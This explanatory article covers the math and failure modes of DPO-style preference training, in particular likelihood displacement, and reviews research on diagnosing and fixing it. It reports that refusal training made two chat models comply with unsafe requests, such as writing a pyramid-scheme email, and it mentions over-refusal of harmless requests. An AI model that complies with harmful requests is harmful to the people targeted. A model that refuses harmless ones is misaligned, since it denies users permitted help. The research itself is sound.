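# Failure modes of offline preference optimization and how they are diagnosed

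## How offline preference optimization works and what it leaves unconstrained

Offline preference optimization fine-tunes a language model on a fixed set of comparisons. Each comparison contains a prompt and two responses, one of which a human or another AI model has marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. The method is called "offline" because the model writes no new responses during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version, usually shortened to DPO.

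DPO simplifies an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first trains a second network, the reward model, to score responses as human judges would. It then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, which requires sampling from the model throughout training. DPO needs neither the reward model nor the sampling. Methods that avoid both are called direct alignment algorithms. In *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course, Nathan Lambert recalls that many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open when DPO appeared in May 2023, and that it took until the autumn to find data and settings that worked for DPO.

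The method is still in use. Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2, all from the second half of 2025, as models trained with DPO or a close variant, though he thinks it produces a solid model rather than the best one. *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026) treats it as a standard approach.

### Response probabilities and preference pairs

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and whatever it has written so far. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

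$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x,\,y_{<k})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $y_{<k}$ is the tokens before the $k$-th. Such products are tiny, so practitioners take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.3, has a log-probability of about -120, which is ordinary and doesn't indicate a bad response. Differences between log-probabilities are easier to interpret. A drop of 10 makes a response $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times less likely.

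Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes before preference optimization. It trains the model on example responses by minimizing $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, so each step makes the example's tokens more probable. SFT has no way to mark a response as one to avoid, whereas a preference pair includes a rejected response $y_l$ along with the prompt $x$ and a chosen response $y_w$ (the subscripts stand for "lose" and "win").

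In the original recipe, the SFT model generates both responses and people choose between them. Rafailov and colleagues expected that most users would prefer to use a public dataset. For users without the model that generated the data, they advised first running SFT on the chosen responses to reduce the mismatch between the model and the data. According to Lambert, a strong AI model now supplies the labels in most DPO datasets. All these versions use a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the SFT checkpoint, as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

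### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO begins from the same objective as RLHF. Suppose a reward function $r(x,y)$ scores responses. The aim is a model with high average reward that stays close to the reference:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses that the model itself produces. The setting $\beta$ controls the strength of the penalty on this divergence, and smaller values allow more movement.

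This problem has an exact solution. Writing out the KL term and dividing by $-\beta$ turns it into a search for the $\pi$ that minimizes the average of $\log\big(\pi/(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta})\big)$. The denominator does not sum to one over all responses, but dividing it by its total, $Z(x)$, makes it a proper probability distribution. The quantity to minimize is then the KL divergence between $\pi$ and that distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best model is

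$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the equation for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

They then put this into the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of choice between two options. In it, the probability that a judge picks $y_w$ over $y_l$ is $\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function. Only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt matters, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Substituting the trainable model for $\pi^*$ and taking the negative logarithm of the recorded choice's probability gives the DPO loss:

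$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Each of the two terms inside the sigmoid is an implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. It is positive if training has made the response more likely than under the reference model, and negative if less likely. The margin $m$ is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and the loss on a single pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$. Lambert's four-line implementation takes $\beta$ and four log-probabilities for each pair (chosen and rejected, under the model and under the reference).

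### The gradient

Differentiating the loss on one pair gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The bracket sets the direction of the update, which pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. But both terms act on the same weights, so a step can lower the chosen response's probability as a side effect of lowering the rejected one's.

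The factor $\beta$ times the sigmoid of minus the margin scales each pair's gradient. At the start of training, the model equals the reference, so the margin is zero and the factor is $\beta/2$. A pair that the model ranks in the wrong order, with a margin of -4, gets a factor of $0.98\beta$, while a pair with a margin of +4 gets $0.018\beta$. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues considered this weighting important because a version without it could make the model degenerate.

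The factor shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so DPO always favors a larger margin. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, traced a form of overfitting to this. If one response always beats another in the data, the loss keeps falling until the loser's probability is zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. Real datasets are prone to this problem because a handful of labels can easily all favor one response even when only 80% of people would prefer it, which makes the preference look certain.

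### IPO, SLiC, KTO and SimPO

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, showed that DPO and two of its relatives differ only in the function wrapped around the margin:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[f(m)\big],\qquad f(m)=\begin{cases}\log(1+e^{-m}) & \text{DPO}\\ (m-1)^2 & \text{IPO}\\ \max(0,\,1-m) & \text{SLiC}\end{cases}$$

Azar and colleagues proposed IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) as a remedy. Its squared loss has a target margin, here 1, and pulls the margin back if it overshoots. (Their version sets a target of $1/(2\tau)$ for the raw difference in log-ratios, which is equivalent, up to a constant factor, when $\beta=2\tau$.) SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) uses a hinge loss, which stops pushing the margin up once it reaches 1. The formula above is a later version of SLiC. The original in *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) compared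 plain log-probabilities without a reference model and added an SFT loss to keep the model near its starting point.

Azar and colleagues compared DPO and IPO on a toy problem with three possible responses and three comparisons, in which the first response beat both others and the second beat the third. DPO moved all the probability onto the first response at every regularization strength they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when regularization was strong.

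KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) does not need preference pairs. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) describes it as maximizing a utility from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people value gains and losses. SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) drops the reference model, scores each response by its average log-probability per token, and requires the chosen response to outscore the rejected one by a set amount.

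### A falling loss with a falling chosen probability

The table shows a single preference pair at the start of training and at two points where training might end, with $\beta=0.1$. The reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of -120 and the rejected response -125.

| | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Implicit rewards (chosen, rejected) | Margin | DPO loss |
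|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | -120 | -125 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Ending A | -130 | -175 | -1, -5 | 4 | 0.018 |
| Ending B | -110 | -155 | +1, -3 | 4 | 0.018 |

In ending A the chosen response has lost 10 units of log-probability, which makes its implicit reward $0.1\times(-10)=-1$. The rejected response has lost 50, for an implicit reward of -5. The margin is therefore 4, and the DPO loss has dropped from 0.693 to about 0.018, even though the chosen response is about 22,000 times less likely than before. In ending B the chosen response is about 22,000 times more likely than before, but the margin and loss are the same, so a trainer who logged only those two values could not tell the endings apart.

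IPO penalizes both endings because it targets a margin of 1. But its loss is zero at log-probabilities of -130 and -145, which give implicit rewards of -1 and -2, even though the chosen response has fallen as far as in ending A. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) criticized IPO and DPO early on for controlling the ratio between the two responses but not how far either one strays from the reference.

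The factor of 22,000 corresponds to a small change per token. If the response is 100 tokens long, a fall in log-probability from -120 to -130 lowers the typical token's probability from 0.30 to 0.27. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) also gives a reason to expect some decline. After SFT on the chosen responses, those responses resemble samples from the reference model. Averaged over such samples, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals minus a KL divergence, so it starts at zero and becomes negative once the model moves away from the reference. Whether the decline does harm depends on which responses become more likely instead.

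### What the loss leaves open

The loss does not determine which responses gain probability when the chosen response loses it. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the fall in the chosen response's probability during successful training "likelihood displacement" and notes that the lost probability has to go to other responses. The amount lost by one exact string of 100 tokens is negligible. But responses share the same weights, so a step that lowers the probability of one tends to lower that of similar responses too, and a one-word answer can have nearly all the probability to lose.

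Azar and colleagues give a small example of how much their loss leaves unconstrained. There are three possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy, and the dataset contains only comparisons between the first two. The loss then fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of those two. If the right ratio is 3 to 1, probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 are optimal, and so are 0.03, 0.01 and 0.96. The third response can therefore take almost all the probability without increasing the loss, even though nobody ever judged it.

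Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues extended the argument to real datasets, which cover a tiny share of possible prompts and responses. They proved that, under conditions that conflicting preferences can satisfy, the loss has infinitely many minima that put probability on responses outside the data. They also observed this in a toy model of text generation with three choices at every step. They trained a small recurrent network on one preferred sequence and then ran DPO, IPO or SLiC on a single preference pair. All three methods put substantial probability on sequences outside the data and lowered the probability of the two sequences in the pair.

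The derivation starts from an objective with a KL penalty, and in theory that penalty survives. Rafailov and colleagues showed that adding the same amount to the reward of *every* response to a prompt leaves the optimal model unchanged, so dropping $Z(x)$ does not change the result. With finite data, though, one can add the same amount to the implicit rewards of only the two responses in a pair. This leaves the loss unchanged but moves probability between that pair and all other responses. Azar and colleagues' proof that IPO has a unique solution relies on the assumption that the data cover every response the reference model can produce, and no text dataset comes close to that.

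A true KL penalty would detect the drift because it averages over the model's own samples, which would include a response whose probability had surged. The offline losses regularize only on responses in the dataset. In a summarization experiment, Tang and colleagues found that this offline regularization tracked the true KL divergence fairly well while the model stayed near the reference, but much less well once a small $\beta$ let it move further away. They found it somewhat reassuring that training always starts at the reference. That is probably a large part of why these methods work as often as they do, because where the loss imposes no constraint, the outcome depends on the starting weights, how the network generalizes and when training stops.

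Preference training sometimes makes models worse. Two models trained to refuse harmful requests began to comply with more of them, and other models began repeating themselves. Safety training on preference pairs has produced over-refusal, in which a model turns down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Summarization models have become worse at handling material unlike their training data. Answers have sometimes been too short and more often too long. As early as 2023, Zhao and colleagues found that their summaries kept getting longer while the loss fell as expected.

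## Likelihood collapse in refusal training that made two models comply

In 2024, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models, Google's Gemma-2B-IT and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse unsafe requests, but both models refused far fewer of them after training. On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on held-out prompts dropped by similar amounts. A trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the result, because the training had no helpfulness goal.

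The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 unsafe requests, about 370 of which were used for training. The model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a judge model labeled each as a refusal or non-refusal. If only one response was a refusal, it was the preferred response. Otherwise, a reward model chose between them (choosing at random gave similar results). Training was a single pass over the data with $\beta=0.1$ and a batch size of 32, or about a dozen updates.

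Because the models started out fairly cautious, over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. For example, when asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, Llama wrote two short refusals that both ended by offering other help, but after training it wrote the email.

A preference pair in which both responses open with "I cannot" does very little to keep the model refusing. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, and the probability of the shared opening cancels out of that ratio. The loss on the pair is therefore the same whether the model opens with "I cannot" 90% of the time or 1% of the time. This doesn't explain why training lowered that probability.

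### Experiments with one-word answers

Razin and colleagues looked for the cause in a much simpler setting. They showed a model a statement, asked whether it was something the model would say, and allowed a one-token answer. After a short SFT stage, they ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt with a single pair of answers, such as "No" preferred over "Never". They repeated this with up to ten prompts for each pair of answers and discarded any run in which the loss rose at some step.

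| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall in the chosen token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | variants of "no", but also Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | variants of "no", but also "yes" and Yeah |
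| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | variants of "sure", but also Maybe, No and Never |

Likelihood displacement is *benign* if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and *catastrophic* if they are much worse. Llama-3-8B's shift in probability from "Yes" to "yes" was benign because the two answers mean the same thing. A shift from "No" to "Yes" is catastrophic because it reverses the answer. In these experiments, such reversals appeared when the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings.

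The reversals were brief, however. The table gives the largest fall between any two points in training, and the chosen token sometimes recovered. In the OLMo-1B runs trained to prefer No over Never, Yes had gained 0.40 on average after five steps. By step 25 it was no longer among the top three gainers in any run, and a variant of "no" with a leading space had gained 0.90. In the Gemma runs with the same pair, and in the Llama runs trained to prefer Sure over Yes, the chosen token finished well above its starting probability. These experiments show that probability can shift temporarily to the opposite answer, but they are weaker evidence that it stays there. The refusal training lasted only about a dozen updates, so it may have stopped during such a shift, though nobody has shown that it did.

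The experiments also show that likelihood collapse does not require limited model capacity, interference between many training examples, responses with many tokens, or an SFT stage, all of which other researchers had proposed as causes. The probability that an 8-billion-parameter model assigned to the chosen answer fell even when it trained on one example with one-token responses. It also fell without the SFT stage, and with IPO in place of DPO.

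### How embeddings determine where the probability goes

The explanation lies in how a language model computes probabilities. The network turns the prompt and any response so far into a vector $h$, the hidden embedding. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has its own vector, the unembedding $W_z$. The token's score is the inner product $\langle W_z,h\rangle$, which is large when the two vectors point in the same direction. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

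When each response is a single token, that total cancels out of the difference between the two log-probabilities:

$$\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)=\langle W_{y_w}-W_{y_l},\,h\rangle$$

A training step that increases this difference moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$. This also changes the score of every other token $z$ in proportion to $\langle W_z,\,W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\rangle$. The tokens whose scores rise most are those aligned with the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens, and they may not resemble the chosen token.

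A made-up example with two-dimensional vectors shows the effect. The first coordinate stands for agreement and the second for emphasis, with No at $(-2,0)$, Never at $(-2,2)$ and Yes at $(2,-1)$. No and Never have the same first coordinate, so subtracting Never from No cancels it and leaves $(0,-2)$, which means "less emphatic". Moving $h$ in that direction lowers the score of Never, raises the score of Yes and leaves the score of No unchanged. In the table, the unembeddings are fixed and $\beta=0.1$.

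| Hidden embedding | P(No) | P(Never) | P(Yes) | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(-1,-1)$, the start | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| $(-1,-3)$ | 0.73 | 0.002 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| $(-1,-5)$ | 0.27 | 0.00001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |

Razin and colleagues measured the same geometry in real models. For Gemma-2B, the difference between the unembeddings of No and Never had a component of length 0.16 along the unembedding of No and a perpendicular component of length 3.14. The perpendicular component was also larger for the other five pairs in the first table.

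Training also changes the unembeddings. Each step adds a multiple of $h$ to the chosen token's unembedding and subtracts the same multiple from the rejected token's, which favors the chosen token. Razin and colleagues proved that in this one-example setting, the chosen token never loses probability if only the unembeddings change. Displacement here therefore requires the hidden embedding to change, which is why they object to treating the squeezing effect, covered in the next section, as the whole cause.

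With longer responses, the chosen response can also lose likelihood because the model uses the same unembeddings at every position, even though it computes a new hidden embedding at each one. When training lowers the probability of the rejected response's tokens, it also changes the scores at any position with a similar hidden embedding, including positions in the chosen response. The more similar the two responses' hidden embeddings are, the more the chosen response's likelihood tends to fall along with the rejected one's. Other pairs in the dataset can add to the fall, even when they don't contradict the pair in question.

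### The CHES score

Razin and colleagues turned this analysis into a number that anyone can compute before training. They call it the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w,y_l)=\Big\langle\sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|}h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}},\;\sum_{k'=1}^{|y_l|}h_{x,\,y_{l,<k'}}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|}h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}}\Big\|^2$$

Here $h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}}$ is the hidden embedding after the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of the chosen response. The first term measures how strongly the two responses' summed embeddings align. The second subtracts the squared norm of the chosen response's sum, which represents how much training on that response raises its probability. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability.

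The CHES score uses a rough approximation. In the exact expression, each inner product between two positions has its own coefficient between -2 and 2, which depends on the model's predictions at those positions. CHES sets every coefficient to 1. Across the models and datasets Razin and colleagues checked, a little over 69% of the coefficients were positive on average, so the approximation gets the sign wrong fairly often.

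The CHES score still worked well in Razin and colleagues' main test. They scored pairs from UltraFeedback, a large dataset of model-written responses with AI ratings, and took five groups of 512 pairs from around the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles. They then trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on each group separately. In all three models, the higher a group's CHES score, the more the likelihood of its chosen responses fell. Training on the lowest-scoring pairs made the chosen responses more likely. The results were similar on AlpacaFarm, a dataset with human preferences, and with IPO.

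Length accounts for some of this. Hidden embeddings in current models nearly all point in broadly similar directions. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of inner products between embeddings of different responses were positive. A longer rejected response therefore adds more positive terms to the score, and high-scoring pairs often had a rejected response longer than the chosen one. The percentile test doesn't show how much of the score's success comes from length alone. Razin and colleagues filtered with a version of the score that divides the first term by $|y_w||y_l|$ and the second by $|y_w|^2$, to avoid selecting pairs by length.

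### Filtering the refusal data

Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher length-normalized scores than pairs with one of each. Training on only the two-refusal pairs lowered refusal rates about as much as training on the full dataset. Training on only the pairs with two non-refusals had a similar effect, which is less surprising because the chosen response in those pairs is itself an answer to an unsafe request.

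Razin and colleagues then trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. They compared the result with two alternatives. One added an SFT term to the DPO loss on the full dataset. The other replaced the models' own responses with "gold" pairs from SORRY-Bench, each containing a refusal and a non-refusal written by other models and labeled by humans.

| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
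|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | -59.2 | -48.1 | fell sharply |
| DPO with SFT term, all pairs | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| DPO, gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |
| DPO, lowest-scoring 5% | -45.7 | -27.7 | rose, by more than with the SFT term |

Filtering the pairs gave better refusal rates than adding the SFT term, even though the chosen responses still became much less likely. Gemma's chosen log-probability fell by 59.2 with all the pairs and by 45.7 with the filtered ones, but its refusal rate rose in one run and fell in the other. Anyone monitoring only the chosen log-probability would have flagged both runs as failures.

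The comparison has a confound, because filtering also reduces the amount of training. Five percent of 370 prompts is about 18 pairs, which fit into a single batch, so one pass over them is one update instead of a dozen. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates dropped when Razin and colleagues kept more. Either the similar pairs or the extra training could explain that drop, and the comparison has no random subset of the same size to separate the two. However, the filtered runs still changed the models substantially, as the falls of 27.7 and 45.7 show, and refusals rose instead of holding steady, which both favor the similarity explanation. The percentile test also avoids the confound because all its groups were the same size.

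### Edit distance, gradient coupling and the push on rejected responses

Pal and colleagues had proposed another measure of similarity earlier in 2024. They found that chosen responses lost probability when the two responses had a small edit distance, meaning that few changes to the text would turn one into the other. Two solutions to a math problem that differ in a single digit are an example. Their remedy, DPOP, subtracts a penalty from the margin $m$ whenever the chosen response drops below its reference probability:

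$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}}=-\log\sigma\Big(m-\lambda\max\Big(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\Big)\Big)$$

The setting $\lambda$ controls the size of the penalty. The two endings in the previous section's example had the same DPO loss of 0.018, but their DPOP losses differ. With $\lambda=1$, the loss is about 6 when the chosen response lost 10 units of log-probability and still 0.018 when it gained 10.

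Edit distance was a less effective diagnostic. When Razin and colleagues repeated their percentile test with pairs ranked by edit distance, the chosen responses gained probability in almost every group, and the few declines were small. The same was true when they ranked pairs by the inner product of the two responses' final hidden embeddings. The findings from Pal and colleagues' controlled experiments may well hold for pairs that differ in one or two tokens. But edit distance doesn't identify the harmful pairs in a general dataset, where two refusals can share few words and still be close in the model's embeddings.

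Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, started from the gradients instead. Write $g_w$ for the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability with respect to the model's weights, and $g_l$ for the rejected response's. After one small step of DPO, the two log-probabilities change by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\approx C\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

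where $C$ is the learning rate times $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. The inner product $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ couples the two responses. If $\|g_w\|^2$ is 4, $\|g_l\|^2$ is 9 and the inner product is 5, then the chosen response changes by $-C$ and the rejected one by $-4C$. Both fall, and the margin still grows.

The coupling can also raise the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries, Yuan and colleagues found that both tended to rise for Mistral 7B and fall for Llama-3 8B. Raising the probability of rejected responses could itself be a problem in safety training, which aims to make certain outputs rarer.

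This account is compatible with the CHES score, which is essentially a low-compute estimate of $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_w\|^2$, the quantity that determines whether the likelihood of the chosen response falls. The score uses only the unembedding part of the gradients and sets all the coefficients to 1. Yuan and colleagues give the general condition, while Razin and colleagues explain what makes the inner product large and offer a way to find the pairs responsible.

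A third explanation says that DPO pushes harder on rejected responses than on chosen ones. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, named three effects: a drastic drop in the rejected response's likelihood, a degradation into merely suppressing rejected responses, and a dispersion of probability to unseen responses. Their derivation compares how sensitive the loss is to each probability:

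$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}=-\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}$$

If the chosen response is 100 times as likely as the rejected one, the loss is 100 times as sensitive to the rejected response's probability as to the chosen one's. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the sensitivity grows without limit.

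The formula is correct, but it overstates the imbalance. Training changes weights, and a given change in the weights moves a tiny probability by only a tiny amount. This cancels the imbalance in the formula, which is why $g_w$ and $g_l$ have the same multiplier, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, in the DPO gradient. That multiplier shrinks toward zero as the rejected response disappears. Any real imbalance must come from the sizes of $g_w$ and $g_l$. Yuan and colleagues often found that $g_l$ was larger, and their condition requires this because an inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths. In a single pair, the chosen response can therefore fall only if $g_l$ is longer than $g_w$ and the two gradients point in similar directions.

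Yan and colleagues also tested a toy model with four prompts and ten possible responses. The chosen responses first gained probability and later lost it, while the two responses outside the data gained. The effect was mildest when both responses in a pair started out likely, as they would if the model had written them itself. They then trained Baichuan2-13B, a Chinese-English model, on math problems. Training on pairs the model had written raised the share of answers with full marks from 32.2% to 37.1%, while training on pairs from elsewhere lowered it to 26.8%. The gap was much smaller for the 33-billion-parameter version, whose share rose from 44.5% to 47.5% with its own pairs and to 46.6% with pairs from elsewhere.

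Yan and colleagues concluded that on-policy data reduces the problem. The refusal experiment is a counterexample, because the models collapsed when trained on pairs they had written themselves, while the gold pairs from other models did no harm. The way the pairs were selected might explain the difference. For each math problem, Yan and colleagues paired the best and worst of eight answers, and they discarded problems on which all the answers were similarly good or bad. The two answers in each of their on-policy pairs therefore differed much more than two refusals of the same request.

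The evidence favors coupled gradients as the mechanism and similar hidden embeddings as the usual reason for the coupling. This account predicts which pairs cause displacement better than edit distance does, and it covers what is right about the third explanation. It is weaker at predicting where the lost probability goes. Razin and colleagues could work out which tokens gain probability in the one-token case, but they found it hard to say which kinds of long response would gain. They established by observation that probability shifted from refusals to harmful answers.

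### Why some fall is expected

A fall in the chosen response's probability is not always a sign of trouble. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues' argument from the previous section predicts some decline after SFT on the chosen responses. In symbols, it rests on

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

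The average therefore can't rise above zero. (This is the "forward" KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's samples, unlike the RLHF penalty.)

The argument is sound and fits some of the refusal results. The likelihood of the chosen responses fell when they were the model's own samples and rose when they came from other models, whose responses had more room to gain. The argument also explains why the filtered runs could succeed despite a large fall in likelihood.

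The formula doesn't make the fall inevitable in the refusal experiment, though. Both responses in each pair were sampled from the starting model, so the formula limits only the average over the two, and the chosen response could still have gained as long as the rejected one lost more. The formula also applies to fresh samples, whereas a model can become more likely to produce the responses it trained on, as happened in the runs with an SFT term.

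Llama's average fall of 48 units is large for short refusals. Over 25 tokens, it would make a typical token about seven times less likely. But even a fall that large shows only that the model has moved far from the reference. Razin and colleagues accept that displacement may often be benign in general instruction training, where DPO has a good record and many answers are acceptable. In math, almost any displacement does harm because few answers are correct.

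### Newer losses and what they cost

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, reduced the weight on the rejected response. They multiply its implicit reward by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO-Shift}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-f\,\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

With $f=0.75$, the loss is now slightly lower for the ending in which the chosen response gained probability (0.038) than for the other ending from the previous section (0.062).

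Yang and colleagues proved that, compared with one step of ordinary DPO, this changes the chosen log-probability by $(1-f)$ times a weighted average of $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$. The inner product was positive for 71.4% of the pairs in UltraFeedback's test set, so the change usually makes the chosen response more likely than DPO would. It also usually shrinks the margin between the two responses, because the effect on the margin depends on $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2$, which was negative for 81.7% of the pairs. Lowering $f$ strengthens both effects, so Yang and colleagues recommend a value close to 1.

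Yan and colleagues had tried nearly the same thing a year earlier. Their Flex-DPO gives the chosen and rejected responses separate values of $\beta$, and a lower value for the rejected response has the same form as a fixed $f$. On a poetry-writing task, with the chosen response's $\beta$ at 0.1, performance stopped improving consistently once the rejected response's $\beta$ fell below about 0.08. They suggest that very low values make the method behave much like SFT, losing the benefit of having a rejected response.

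Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, changed the penalty from which DPO derives its loss. An $f$-divergence measures how far apart two distributions are by applying a function $f$ to the ratio $t=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ and averaging the result over the reference model's responses. (This $f$ is unrelated to the factor in DPO-Shift.) The KL divergence is the case $f(t)=t\log t$.

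The DPO loss is equally consistent with a weaker objective that penalizes divergence from the reference model only on the responses in the dataset. If some response outside the data has a reward at least as high as those inside it, which is very likely when the data contain two responses per prompt, the best policy under the weaker objective can move probability to that response without penalty. Each response in the data then ends up with a ratio of policy to reference probability at or below the value where $f$, the function that defines the divergence, is lowest. For the KL divergence that value is $1/e$, so both the chosen and the rejected response keep at most 37% of their reference probability.

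Pipano and colleagues therefore concluded that $f$ must reach its minimum at a ratio of 1 or higher to avoid a built-in decline. They chose $f(t)=\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, whose minimum is at 1, and named the resulting loss SquaredPO. It replaces the implicit reward with $\beta(\log t)/t$, so the effective $\beta$ grows as a response becomes less likely. With $\beta=0.1$, a rejected response that loses 3 units of log-probability adds 6 to the margin. Under DPO, it would have to lose 60 units to add the same amount. The SquaredPO loss is therefore close to zero before the model has moved far.

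Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR summaries for four passes over the data. SquaredPO reduced displacement, held up better than DPO under long training, and performed competitively on standard benchmarks. But meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that the chosen response will become more likely. The function $(\log t)/t$ peaks at $t=e$, so the loss doesn't reward raising a chosen response's log-probability by more than one unit. This is a real limitation when the goal is to teach the model to produce the chosen responses, such as correct solutions to math problems.

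Unlike filtering, which discarded 95% of the refusal data, these losses still let a model learn from close pairs. Yang and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback without removing such pairs, including one in which Dan gets a coke out of the cooler in both answers. DPO-Shift could still outperform DPO on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, but this evidence is indirect because the gain may have come from the other pairs. The SFT term in the refusal experiment provides more direct evidence, because it prevented the drop in refusals with every close pair still in the data.

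Yuan and colleagues' analysis suggests a more targeted approach. In simplified settings, they showed that the inner product between two whole responses grows as the responses share more tokens, even though the inner products at individual tokens can be small or negative. The words two refusals share may therefore cause much of the coupling, while the words that differ determine which refusal is preferred. Yuan and colleagues proposed a loss with a learned mask that excludes most tokens, so the model trains only on the rest.

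## Repetition after preference training

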